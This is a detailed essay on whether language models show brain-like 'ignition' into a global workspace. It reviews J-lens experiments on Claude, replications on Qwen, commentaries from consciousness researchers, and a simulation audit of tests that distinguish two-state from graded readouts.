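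Recurrent processing theory, inspired partly by Victor Lamme's work on feedback in visual areas, seems to rule out substituting depth for recurrence, because it holds that a single forward sweep is unconscious however far it travels. Gurnee and colleagues reply that the theory draws support from the finding that conscious perception takes longer than such a sweep. The key factor might then be the number of consecutive processing steps. The brain gets these steps by reusing a shallow network, while a transformer gets them from its many layers. The layers before the J-space becomes meaningful could correspond to the brain's delay before access. But recurrent loops would also produce a long delay, so the timing alone doesn't favour depth over recurrence.

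The ten-layer example supports part of the argument, since it amplifies small differences and separates similar inputs late without a loop. But it doesn't show that training makes a language model do this. How far depth can replace a loop also depends on what ignition means. If it means that one content quickly gains a large advantage and becomes widely available, depth may be enough. If it means that the system could settle into either of two stable states under the same input, a single dense pass can't do it, however many layers it has.

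## Measurements of reportable representations in Claude and open models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a search in Claude for the kind of sharp switch that depth can produce without a loop. Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on two other Claude models. They identify the workspace with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, so whether a content counts as entering the workspace depends on this method.

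### How the J-lens reads a vector

The J-lens estimates which words a vector inside the model makes more likely, immediately or later in the text. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t. A tiny change to this vector changes the vectors in the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, where each entry gives the change in one number of a final vector per unit of change in one number of h_ℓ,t.

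A Jacobian from a single text reflects both the model's general tendency to put a content into words and what that particular text does with the content. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 texts, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

For example, suppose that strengthening a direction raises the score of "France" by 1 in each of ten texts. It also raises the score of "Paris" by 5 in the one text that asks for a capital, but doesn't change it in the other nine. Averaged over all ten texts, "France" gains 1 and "Paris" gains 0.5, so the average links the direction to the country rather than to the answer to one question about it.

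To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, and the matrix W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, producing a ranked list of tokens. Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction in layer ℓ associated with that token's score.

An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by J_ℓ and works well only in later layers. Another, the tuned lens, uses a map trained to predict the model's output, so it is likely to miss intermediate steps. In one prompt, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards (Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of the model's depth), while the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The J-lens is better for studying access because it is less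 likely to show an upcoming answer that the model is not yet using.

### How large the J-space is

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so unrestricted combinations of them could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and only with positive weights. The J-space is the set of vectors these combinations can produce, and an activation's J-space component is the nearest vector in this set. After subtracting the variance that the same number of random directions would explain, this component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

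This definition allows entry to be gradual, because token scores vary continuously and an activation can lie closer to the J-space or further from it. But many of the experiments count a token as present only if it ranks in the top 1, 10 or 25, and such a cut-off can make a gradual rise look like a sudden entry.

J-lens readouts become meaningful around layer 38, and from around layer 92 they mostly show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues treat the layers in between as the workspace. They caution that sampling only 25 layers makes its boundaries look sharper than they are, and that the transition is more gradual in some models. They also can't tell whether the early layers lack reportable content or the J-lens fails to read it.

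### What happens when researchers swap or remove J-space content

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on output, so they are guaranteed to have some link with verbal report. The swap experiments show more than this link. When a prompt told Claude to think of a sport and name it, Claude answered "Soccer". After the researchers exchanged the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position, it answered "Rugby". Another prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer.

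Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a direction outside the J-space could work equally well. They built representations of concepts without the J-lens, split each into its J-space component and the rest, and swapped the two parts separately.

| What they swapped | New item among the five likeliest reports | New answer likeliest in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
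| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance of these representations in the report experiment and 10–15% in the two-step questions, but it produced most of the effect. The effect of the remaining component mostly disappeared when the J-space couldn't change.

The same swap of France for China also changed Claude's answers to separate questions about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts whose J-lens vectors were only weakly active before the swap. Contents in the J-space therefore seem to differ in strength. Dehaene and Naccache accept such differences in intensity and claim only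 that a content's presence is all-or-none.

Some processing doesn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude worked on a Spanish passage, Claude named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This resembles the difference in people between information they can report and information that guides their behaviour without being reportable.

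In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for tokens the model was already likely to write next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. Performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less when Claude could write out its steps. In a summary for the public, Anthropic says the model lost its "higher-order cognitive functions" and lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. The claim about recall is too broad, because the removal also lowered performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

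Dehaene and Naccache describe another removal experiment, which they had prompted researchers to run. Claude read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and was told to name either that concept or a different one from the same category. Removing the concept's J-lens vector from the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name the concept, but made Claude about five times as likely to name it when told to name a different one. Withholding an obvious response is a standard test of conscious control in people.

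Swaps and removals establish that J-space content matters once it is there. They don't show whether it got there gradually or suddenly.

### Blending two countries

To study entry, Gurnee and colleagues used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentence openings such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", each followed by a country name. They replaced the name's input vector with the blend of two country vectors introduced earlier and raised α from 0 (purely country B) to 1 (purely country A). At each layer, they recorded the activation h(α) at the position of the blend.

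Their main readout doesn't use the J-lens. It measures how far the activation has moved along the straight line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A:

s(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

This share is always 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it was near 0 below a threshold value of α and near 1 above it. The switch remained about equally sharp in all later layers.

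The researchers then recorded the J-lens rank of whichever of the two countries scored higher. In the first layers, neither ranked high. A few layers later, one country name appeared in the readout for clear inputs but not for ambiguous ones. By layer 38, one appeared even for the most ambiguous blends. When the researchers measured the share using only the two countries' J-lens directions, they found a similar switch, but it became sharp at somewhat earlier layers than the switch in the full activation.

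For the most ambiguous blends, middle- and late-layer responses to individual prompts fell into two groups, one favouring each country. This split was especially pronounced in the J-space.

The pattern resembles the brain's response to masked digits, where only the late wave followed the S-shaped curve of visibility reports. The method also avoids some problems that can create a false switch. The readout involves no softmax, and the researchers recorded activity at the country's own position, where the next word usually doesn't have to name a country, which reduces the risk that the switch merely reflects the choice of an output. They also lined up the trials by their thresholds, so averaging can't hide a sharp step.

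### Why a sharp switch may not be ignition

A response that becomes steeper with depth could produce everything the researchers observed, including the two groups, without two separate states. Suppose that in a late layer the share follows a logistic curve with a steepness k of 500 per unit of α, so that it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over less than 0.01 of the scale. If the most ambiguous blends miss their prompts' exact thresholds by a standard deviation σ of 0.005, then kσ is 2.5, which is above √2, the value at which the distribution of shares starts to have two peaks. In an early layer where the share equals α, the same misses would leave each prompt's share very close to its threshold value.

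Unlike the vowel experiment, where the lowest dose was noise with no vowel in it, the blends contain a clear country at both ends of the scale and half of each in the middle. The result shows that the model settles on one of two interpretations, much as people do with an ambiguous picture. It doesn't show what happens when the strength of a single content increases from zero.

The switch also appears in the full activation, most of whose variance lies outside the J-space. Workspace theorists could explain this by saying that ignition also strengthens the circuits that first extracted the information. A simpler explanation is that a blended vector corresponds to no real token, and layers trained only on real tokens may pull it towards the nearest familiar one. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with ignition in a related finding by Janiak and colleagues, in which middle-layer representations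 barely changed over stretches of a blend between two inputs and then changed abruptly. But sorting inputs into categories would have the same effect in a model without a workspace.

The slightly earlier switch in the J-space is the best sign that it plays a special part, but timing alone can't show that the J-space causes the rest of the activation to switch. To test for causation, researchers would have to hold J-space content fixed during the blend and check whether the remaining activation still settled on one country.

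### How many contents fit at once

If the workspace has a limited capacity, contents should displace one another. To estimate the capacity, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each activation from an increasing number of J-lens vectors until another vector improved the reconstruction no more than it would in a comparison using random directions. This gave an estimate of about 25 active directions, far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, but several vectors may belong to one idea.

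The researchers had Claude read lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words Claude had not yet read. The readout evidently reflected the category rather than a memory of each word.

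Old words left the readout quickly when the category changed. After eight animals, a single colour word was enough for colours to dominate the readout. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed in the readout throughout its block and disappeared within the first few words of the next. Words could otherwise remain for much longer, so the new content removed them.

Dehaene and Naccache take these results to mean that the J-space holds many tokens but only a few coherent ideas, which would make it more like the human workspace than the figure of 25 suggests. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that counting active vectors could instead underestimate capacity, because the J-lens has no vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write.

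Displacement in a ranking is also weaker evidence of competition than it seems. If 30 colour words become more active than every animal word, the animals drop out of the top 25 even if their activity hasn't changed. Gurnee and colleagues checked that their main findings didn't depend on a cut-off of 25, but words can be displaced this way in any ranking. Measuring the strength of each animal's vector before and after the first colour word would show whether the new category suppresses the old one.

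### Holding a thought while doing arithmetic

Interference between tasks is a more direct test of competition. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think about two concepts at once. Both appeared in the J-space, even at the same position in the text. But the model had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem in the J-space while also representing another concept. They suggest that task difficulty may determine whether contents exclude one another. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss of performance as moderate.

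The coexistence of two concepts is hard to reconcile with the strict 1998 version of the theory, which allows only one content at a time. A defender could answer that the two concepts form a single combined thought. The decline in arithmetic performance suggests a shared resource, but it doesn't suggest that contents enter all at once.

It is also difficult to compare the size of this interference in models and humans. People doing two tasks at once are often hundreds of milliseconds slower on one of them. A model can't take longer over a silent calculation because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so interference has to appear as errors, weaker representations or results that emerge in later layers.

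### How far the results meet Dehaene and Naccache's test

Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary in May and June 2026, while Anthropic's team was still adding analyses, partly in response to their questions. They originally objected that the paper established limited capacity but not nonlinear, competitive and all-or-none entry into the workspace. The later analyses partly address each of the three tests they proposed.

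| Proposed test | Closest analysis by Gurnee and colleagues | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the contrast of an image and compare early layers with the J-space | Blends of two country names, with a graded early response and a sharp later one | Both ends of the scale contain a country, so the dose never starts from nothing |
| Hold the image at threshold and look for two peaks across runs | Two groups of responses to the most ambiguous blends | The groups come from different prompts, not from repeated runs |
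| Hold two concepts in mind at once | Two concepts can coexist, but arithmetic suffers | The cost is moderate and depends on the task |

After seeing these analyses, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that the J-space quickly moves to an "all-or-none representation of one of the possibilities", but they did not change their earlier verdict on ignition. They also found it unclear whether the J-space has limits similar to those of the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues call the effect "ignition-like" and also say it is unclear whether the competition they observed mirrors ignition in the brain.

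The image experiment would fill the largest gap. A picture of a dog at zero contrast shows no dog, so researchers could test whether the J-lens score for "dog" climbs steadily from its baseline as contrast increases, or stays at baseline up to some contrast and then rises abruptly. They would also need to compare this with representations outside the J-space in the same layers. Otherwise, a general sharpening with depth could again be mistaken for entry into a workspace.

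Dehaene and Naccache see another hint of all-or-none coding in the "spiky" distribution of J-space activity. Spikiness is measured by excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and grows when rare, extreme values account for much of the variation. A token that is fully active 1% of the time and otherwise inactive would have an excess kurtosis of about 95. But a distribution with one peak and long tails can reach the same value, so spikiness shows that strong activity is rare but doesn't rule out intermediate activity.

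They also suggested a test of whether the workspace can bridge a gap in time. In the version tried on Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words between them. In preliminary results, removing J-space content impairs prediction of the last word when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent. This supports a role for the J-space in linking separated items. It doesn't show whether content enters suddenly, because weak, graded content could also bridge a gap.

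### One mechanism or many

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues describe how accessible representations might not form a unified stream. Some representations might be accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with separate mechanisms for each and little influence between them. The J-lens could find both kinds simply because both affect later words.

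They also stress that there is no mechanistic account of how information enters the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious gap for ignition, because feedback makes entry sudden in the brain models and no corresponding mechanism has been identified in Claude. The switch between countries might come from circuits that deal only with place names, and other contents might enter gradually.

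Some evidence suggests that different J-space contents share the same machinery. Gurnee and colleagues identified attention heads (units that carry information between positions) that copy J-space directions especially strongly and faithfully. When they switched off the top 1% of heads by this measure, the rate at which Claude reported a concept injected into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find this inconclusive because the heads were selected on averages over many directions, and each head might handle only a fragment of the J-space. The heads also distribute content that is already in the J-space, so they can't explain how it got there.

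Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, has a more basic objection. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, he calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" and argues that no control in the paper solves the problem, because it lies in the method everything else depends on. Selecting directions by their effect on words does build in part of the result on verbal report, but this doesn't apply to the blend experiment, whose main readout doesn't use the J-lens. Hoel is also criticizing the J-space as a measure of consciousness, whereas Gurnee and colleagues make claims about access and take no position on felt experience. His objection therefore has little bearing on whether entry is sudden.

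### Replications on open models

Anthropic's models are closed, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the same activations. Gurnee and colleagues released code for computing the J-lens, and the public website Neuronpedia shows its readouts for several open models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, received an early draft and tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They averaged over only 25 texts, but that should be enough, because ten worked almost as well as 1,000 in Gurnee and colleagues' tests.

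The results were mixed:

- Swapping J-lens vectors changed verbal reports in the expected direction, but weakly.
- Instructions to think about a concept influenced J-lens readouts with moderate success.
- The layers formed bands like Claude's but less cleanly, with two or three overlapping bands where Claude has one workspace.
- Tests with multilingual prompts and misspelt words replicated.
- Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

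On two-step questions in Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computes the intermediate first. Qwen failed to show this pattern, and swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related representations, so swapping one partly swaps the other.

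Nanda says he replicated the paper's core claims, which he takes to be that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it. He has no strong opinion on whether this memory resembles a global workspace. The replication supports using the J-lens to read models other than Claude, though less clearly for intermediate steps in reasoning. It adds no evidence about ignition, because the experiments he lists don't include the blended countries, the word lists or the dual task. A quick trial on a much larger Qwen model tested only whether the lens worked there.

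In preliminary work, Nanda found that when Qwen read a sentence of unclear genre, such as a line of verse that at first looked like prose, the J-lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Words such as "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. When Nanda's team steered the model away from these tokens, it recognised puns, rhymes and other wordplay less often, although he hasn't ruled out that the steering simply disrupted the model.

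If the finding holds up, an ambiguous input can evoke a third representation, one of the ambiguity itself. The share used in the blend experiment can't detect this because it measures only how far an activation has moved from one country towards the other. Ambiguity between two word meanings may work differently from ambiguity about a sentence's genre, but a replication of the blend experiment could easily check which other tokens appear near the threshold.

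## How often a two-state verdict is wrong on simulated data

A two-state model best described late brain responses to faint vowels, and Claude's responses to ambiguous country blends fell into two groups. A graded system might have produced either pattern. Researchers can measure how often a test mistakes a graded system for a two-state one by running it on simulated data, because they choose the process that generates the data. With real recordings, nobody knows independently whether the brain or language model has two states. Van Rooyen used simulated data to measure how often the vowel test goes wrong when applied to a language model.

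### Testing without a cut-off

A simple way to look for all-or-none entry is to choose a cut-off, count every trial above it as an entry, and plot the share of entries against the dose. This can make a steady rise look like a switch. Suppose the readout equals the number of clues in a text plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a cut-off of 4, the share of entries is 2% at three clues, 50% at four and 98% at five. With a cut-off of 6, the same readouts appear to switch at six clues.

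A threshold-free test avoids this by comparing the whole distribution of readouts with what one state or two would produce. The simplest example is Hartigan's dip test. It plots the share of trials at or below each value and measures the largest gap between this curve and the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could produce. It assumes independent trials but no particular shape for the peaks. It misses two states whose readouts overlap too much to form separate peaks.

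Mixture models can detect groups that overlap more. The researcher fits one normal distribution, then a mixture of two, and compares them with a measure such as the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = p ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here p is the number of parameters, n the number of trials and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. A lower score is better. A mixture of two normal distributions with separate means and spreads has three more parameters than a single normal distribution, which adds about 21 points to its score at 1,000 trials. But if the mixture raises the average log-likelihood by only 0.02 per trial, its score drops by 40 points, so it is still preferred. The comparison assumes that the readouts within each state are normally distributed. A single skewed state breaks this assumption, and two normal curves will usually fit it better than one.

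The vowel experiment used the held-out log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that a fitted model assigns to the trials left out of the fitting. This score can compare any models, and on average the true distribution scores highest. The held-out trials must not have influenced the fitting. The score also ranks only the models that the researcher included, so a two-state model can score highest because every graded model included was poor.

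### Two smooth concepts that look like two states

All of these methods can wrongly find two states if the researcher pools easier and harder concepts, because pooling can produce two peaks without a second state. For example, a language model's readout for each of two concepts might follow a logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a midpoint at three clues for concept A and seven for concept B.

| Clues | Concept A | Concept B | Pooled mean | Pooled standard deviation |
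|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

At five clues, half of the pooled trials are at 0.88 and half at 0.12. The spread also peaks at the middle dose, as it did for vowels near the threshold of hearing.

The log score can strongly favor a two-state model even when the data come from two graded curves with different midpoints. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the readouts at five clues, a two-state model with peaks at 0.12 and 0.88 has an average log score of 0.19 per trial. A graded model with one midpoint for all concepts scores −0.49, because it has to cover both groups with a single wide bell curve.

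The remedy is to let the midpoint differ between concepts and to score all trials of a new concept together. Suppose the graded model gives midpoints of three and seven clues equal probability. This uncertainty lowers its log score by ln 2, or 0.69, but only once per concept, because all of a concept's trials share one midpoint. The two-state model loses the same amount on every trial, because it treats each trial as a new coin toss. With ten trials at five clues, the graded model scores 0.62 higher per trial.

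With this remedy, the test would call a model graded even if every concept switched on abruptly, always at its own fixed number of clues. At a fixed dose, each concept's readouts would be all high or all low, with no mixture for the test to detect. Van Rooyen therefore notes that a graded verdict with steep curves is still compatible with all-or-none entry for each concept.

He applies the same caution to the blended countries, where the two groups come from different prompts. The sharpness of the switch within a single prompt is better evidence because it doesn't depend on pooling.

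### How the cross-entropy audit works

Van Rooyen's cross-entropy audit applies to tests that set a dose on each trial, reduce the trial to one readout, and compare models of how the readouts are distributed. It puts the comparisons for brains and language models on one scale, requires the researcher to declare the choices behind the verdict, and counts wrong verdicts on data with known answers.

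The scale is the difference between two models' held-out log scores. For n held-out trials with readouts y, a graded model Q₁ and a two-state model Q₂, the difference is

Δ = (ln Q₂(y) − ln Q₁(y)) / n

A positive value favours two states. If P is the true distribution, the expected difference is

(H(P, Q₁) − H(P, Q₂)) / n, with H(P, Q) = −E_P[ln Q]

where E_P is the average over data drawn from P. H is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly Q predicts data from P. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

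This difference doesn't depend on the units of measurement. If a researcher multiplies all readouts by 1,000, both models' densities shrink by a factor of 1,000 and both log scores fall by 6.9 per trial, so Δ stays the same. Δ can therefore be reported in the same unit for brain voltages and a network's activations, but the sizes of the effects still aren't comparable, because the stimuli, readouts and competing models all differ.

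The audit also requires researchers to declare five choices that they made for human listeners. Each choice may no longer be justified when the test is applied to another system.

| Choice | Vowel test on people | Version for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Competing models | One null, one graded and one two-state model | Four graded and four two-state models |
| Fitting | Within each participant, on four fifths of the trials | On four fifths of the concepts, which also decide which graded and which two-state model compete |
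| Sampling unit | Participant | Concept |
| Target of the uncertainty interval | None stated | The average score difference over repeated runs of the whole procedure |
| Decision rule | Model probabilities in successive 30-millisecond windows | Two-state if the 95% interval lies above zero, graded if it lies below, otherwise inconclusive |

The extra graded models include ordinary variation that could be mistaken for two states. In one, concepts have different midpoints. In another, readouts scatter more widely for some concepts than for others. A third allows skewed readouts.

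For the simulations, van Rooyen copied the dimensions of a draft study in which each text has eight slots for descriptive clauses. The dose is the number of clauses that describe the unnamed target concept, so at a dose of three, the other five clauses describe different concepts. A dataset contains 64 concepts at seven doses from zero to eight, with four texts in each of six text frames for every concept and dose, for a total of 10,752 trials. He simulated only the readouts, not the language model, the texts or the decoder.

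### False verdicts and missed states

He generated 1,000 datasets at each of twelve graded settings. When he applied the human test's graded and two-state models unchanged, he got a two-state verdict on 989 of the 12,000 datasets and an inconclusive result on another 1,147.

Nearly all the errors came from two settings. In the worse one, the concepts' midpoints had a standard deviation of two clues, and the test called 651 of the 1,000 datasets two-state. It was inconclusive on the other 349, so it never gave the right answer. This is the pooling trap with 64 concepts instead of two. When the standard deviation was one clue, the test called no dataset two-state. Another 337 errors came from the setting where concepts differed most in how widely their readouts scattered, and one came from a milder version of that setting. The remaining nine settings produced no errors.

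The total of 989 depends on the chosen settings, so it is not a general error rate. It isn't the error rate of the human experiment either, because van Rooyen took only the two models' equations from that experiment and used his own sampling unit, interval and decision rule. The 651 errors do show that a two-state verdict can be worthless when concepts differ and the graded model doesn't account for those differences.

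The adapted procedure returned no two-state verdict on any of the 12,000 graded datasets. With no errors in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on the error rate at a setting is

1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%. A procedure could achieve this by never reporting two states at all, so he also generated 600 datasets from two-state models. The adapted procedure detected 599 and was inconclusive on the other.

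He later ran the dip test and the normal mixtures on the same simulated data.

| Method | Two-state verdicts on 12,000 graded datasets | Two-state verdicts on 600 two-state datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Dip test | 0 | 18 |
| One or two normal distributions, compared by BIC | 5,577 | 412 |
| Adapted procedure | 0 | 599 |

The dip test made no errors on graded data but missed nearly all of the two-state data. The normal mixture models instead misclassified graded data as two-state in settings where concepts differed or readouts were skewed. Van Rooyen also tried Rahbar's measure of how steeply a readout rises from layer to layer. Fitted to dose instead of depth, it took overlapping values for graded and two-state data.

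The adapted procedure had an advantage because its graded models included every kind of variation that van Rooyen used to generate the graded data. A real language model's readouts may vary in a way that none of the eight models describes, and the simulations don't show what the procedure would do then. Both kinds of dataset were also easy to classify. On the graded datasets, no interval's upper end came closer to zero than −0.0067 nats per trial, so the study didn't test cases where the two accounts predict almost equally well. On the two-state datasets, detection was almost perfect even for the weakest effect, so the study doesn't show how weak an effect has to be before the procedure misses it.

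### Intervals that are too narrow

Even when the verdict is correct, the uncertainty reported with it can be wrong. To check the 95% intervals, van Rooyen averaged the score differences from the 1,000 datasets at each setting and counted how many intervals contained this average. He had required at least 90% of them to contain it. Six of the twelve settings fell short, at 89.4%, 88.5%, 84.8%, 81.9%, 78.0% and 21.6%. The first two are too close to 90% to count as clear failures.

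Part of the problem is how he computed the intervals. He repeatedly resampled concepts within groups of eight related concepts, which makes the estimated uncertainty about 6% too small. Correcting for this raised the two borderline settings above 90%, but not the other four.

The worst setting was where concepts differed most in scatter. A few extreme datasets dominated its average, probably because the two-state models can't fit a concept with unusually scattered readouts and are penalized heavily for it. In a second batch of 1,000 datasets at this setting, removing a single dataset moved the average from −6.87 to −4.22 nats per trial, and this instability makes the average hard for any interval to capture reliably.

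The narrow intervals did not cause false verdicts here because they were all far below zero. Closer to zero, an interval that is too narrow excludes zero too often, which turns inconclusive results into verdicts and makes detection look better than it is. Van Rooyen therefore considers the procedure unfit for a confirmatory study until he fixes the interval.

His proposed repair limits each concept's score difference to between −0.03 and 0.03 nats per trial, so that one extreme concept can't dominate. On the saved simulations it again produced no false two-state verdicts, and it detected 399 of 400 datasets with either of the two stronger effects. But for the weakest effect, it missed all 100 datasets in which concepts had different thresholds or the two states had different spreads. He has not yet validated the repair on new data.

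### A second look at the vowel experiment

The audit also matters for the best human evidence for two states. When van Rooyen re-analysed the recordings that Sergent and colleagues released, the two-state model again did slightly better than the graded model in the late period. Between 435 and 495 milliseconds, it predicted better in 12 to 14 of the 20 participants, by an average of 0.0025 to 0.003 nats per trial. Over the roughly 180 trials in each held-out block, that makes the data about 1.5 to 1.7 times as probable under the two-state model as under the graded one. The graded model's per-trial lead over the null model was about 30 times larger.

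The published probability above 95% also depended partly on the null model. It includes a correction for the possibility that all three models are equally common among people. The null model's poor predictions nearly rule out that possibility and so shrink the correction, but they don't help decide whether there are one or two states. Comparing only the graded and two-state models lowered the probability for two states from 0.999 at its highest to between 0.81 and 0.86.

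He also compared the models on data from the session in which participants had no task, a comparison the original article did not report. The graded model ranked highest from 225 to 645 milliseconds, though no window passed his correction for testing many windows. This weakens the case that the late split does not depend on reporting, a case based on the peak in variability and on people's answers about what was on their minds. A decision applied to a graded signal would produce this difference between sessions. But people without a task also needed louder vowels, so perhaps too few of the six levels were above their threshold for two states to show.

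Variation in timing can also favor the two-state model. Suppose every vowel produces a response of the same size, but on some trials it arrives 80 milliseconds late. A fixed 30-millisecond window will catch the peak on some trials and miss it on others, and only the two-state model can fit this extra spread. To remove the imbalance, van Rooyen built new versions of both models in which each trial's response could vary in timing and size. He scored 16 successive windows of each trial together.

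Before applying this matched comparison to the real recordings, he tried it on simulated participants. It correctly classified 49 of 50 sets from the fitted two-state model as two-state. It gave that verdict to none of the sets from his four graded settings, or from four further settings that departed from both kinds of model.

For the final check, he resampled the recorded trials at each sound level and shifted their averages to match a graded model. Of these 100 sets, 12 came out as two-state, though his rule allowed at most one. The original window-by-window rule classified 39 as two-state. We can't count these two-state verdicts as errors because the right answer for these sets is unknown. The resampled trials keep whatever structure the brain responses had, which might include two states or some other feature that neither model describes.

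One such feature is the peak in variability at intermediate sound levels. By van Rooyen's criterion, the peak appeared in the real recordings and in all 100 resampled sets, but in none of the 50 sets simulated from the fitted two-state model. The model is supposed to explain the peak but does not reproduce its actual size. Each sound level also mixes two vowels, and a listener's threshold shifts from moment to moment. The pooling trap may therefore also affect human data, even from a single participant, and no model in either analysis allows for it.

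On the real recordings, the two-state model's advantage in the matched comparison was 0.0046 nats per trial, with a 95% interval from −0.0003 to 0.0094, which includes zero. Because the resampled sets failed the check and the procedure could not process some of the simulated sets, he could not reach a verdict in either direction under his rules. Under a separate rule, he could exclude a two-state advantage of 0.0114 or more, which is a third of the advantage in data from the simplest fitted two-state model. The human evidence still favours two states during the task, but less strongly than the original probabilities suggested.

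### No confirmatory data from a language model

Van Rooyen reports no confirmatory language-model data, but he ran the adapted procedure once on real activations from Qwen3.6-27B, an open 64-layer model, to check that it worked. At layer 41, with 16 concepts and 2,688 trials, the procedure returned a graded verdict. The score difference was −0.116 nats per trial, with an interval from −0.137 to −0.093.

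He does not treat this as evidence about the model, because the texts were a development version, he read only one layer, and he had measured the detection rate with 64 concepts, not 16. The decoder adds uncertainty too, because he trained it to separate texts with eight clues from texts with none, then applied it to texts in between. Nobody has checked whether reducing the activations to this one direction can hide two states or make them appear where there are none.

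### Why a low error rate does not establish access

The audit measures how reliably a test identifies the kind of process that generated the readouts. Whether two-state readouts indicate access is a separate question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is intended to measure. Even a perfect test could correctly find two states in a circuit that detects one decisive clue but doesn't send the result anywhere else.

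A test that rarely misclassifies distributions may still provide little evidence of access. Suppose a test detects 99% of two-state distributions and wrongly reports two states for 1% of graded ones. By Bayes' rule, a two-state verdict then multiplies the odds of a two-state distribution by 99. Now suppose that 60% of accessed contents produce two-state distributions, and so do 50% of contents that the system never accesses. The test will return a two-state verdict for 59.8% of accessed contents and 50% of the others, so the verdict multiplies the odds of access by only 1.2. The audit estimates the test's detection and false-positive rates, but not how often accessed and unaccessed contents produce two-state distributions.

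Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, divides this gap into two problems, calibration and transfer. Calibration would require artificial systems already known to be conscious or unconscious, so that researchers could compare how often an indicator appears in each group, but no such systems are available. Researchers instead transfer the indicator's weight from humans and animals, which assumes that it relates to consciousness the same way in machines. Koch proposes testing this assumption by comparing systems that differ in physical make-up, causal organisation and dynamics, such as living neurons connected to computers and simulations based on a brain's wiring. A stable pattern across these systems would make the transfer more plausible but wouldn't prove that it is valid.

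Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, point out that the human experiments compare conscious with unconscious processing in people who are conscious. That contrast may differ from the one between a conscious being and a system with no consciousness at all. They liken the method to looking for the marks of life by comparing living animals with dead ones. Dead animals decompose, but a rock's failure to decompose doesn't make it alive. The corresponding worry for ignition is that a sharp late response distinguishes seen from unseen words in a brain that has a workspace, but also occurs in systems without one.

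In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object in general to using human psychological tests on AI. As van Rooyen summarises their argument, a score means the same thing for people and models only if those with the same underlying trait would respond in the same way. In their example, the link between a personality question and the trait it should measure was less than half as strong in a language model as in people. They want tests designed for AI from the start. Van Rooyen replies that such tests would also need an audit, because they would involve the same five choices.

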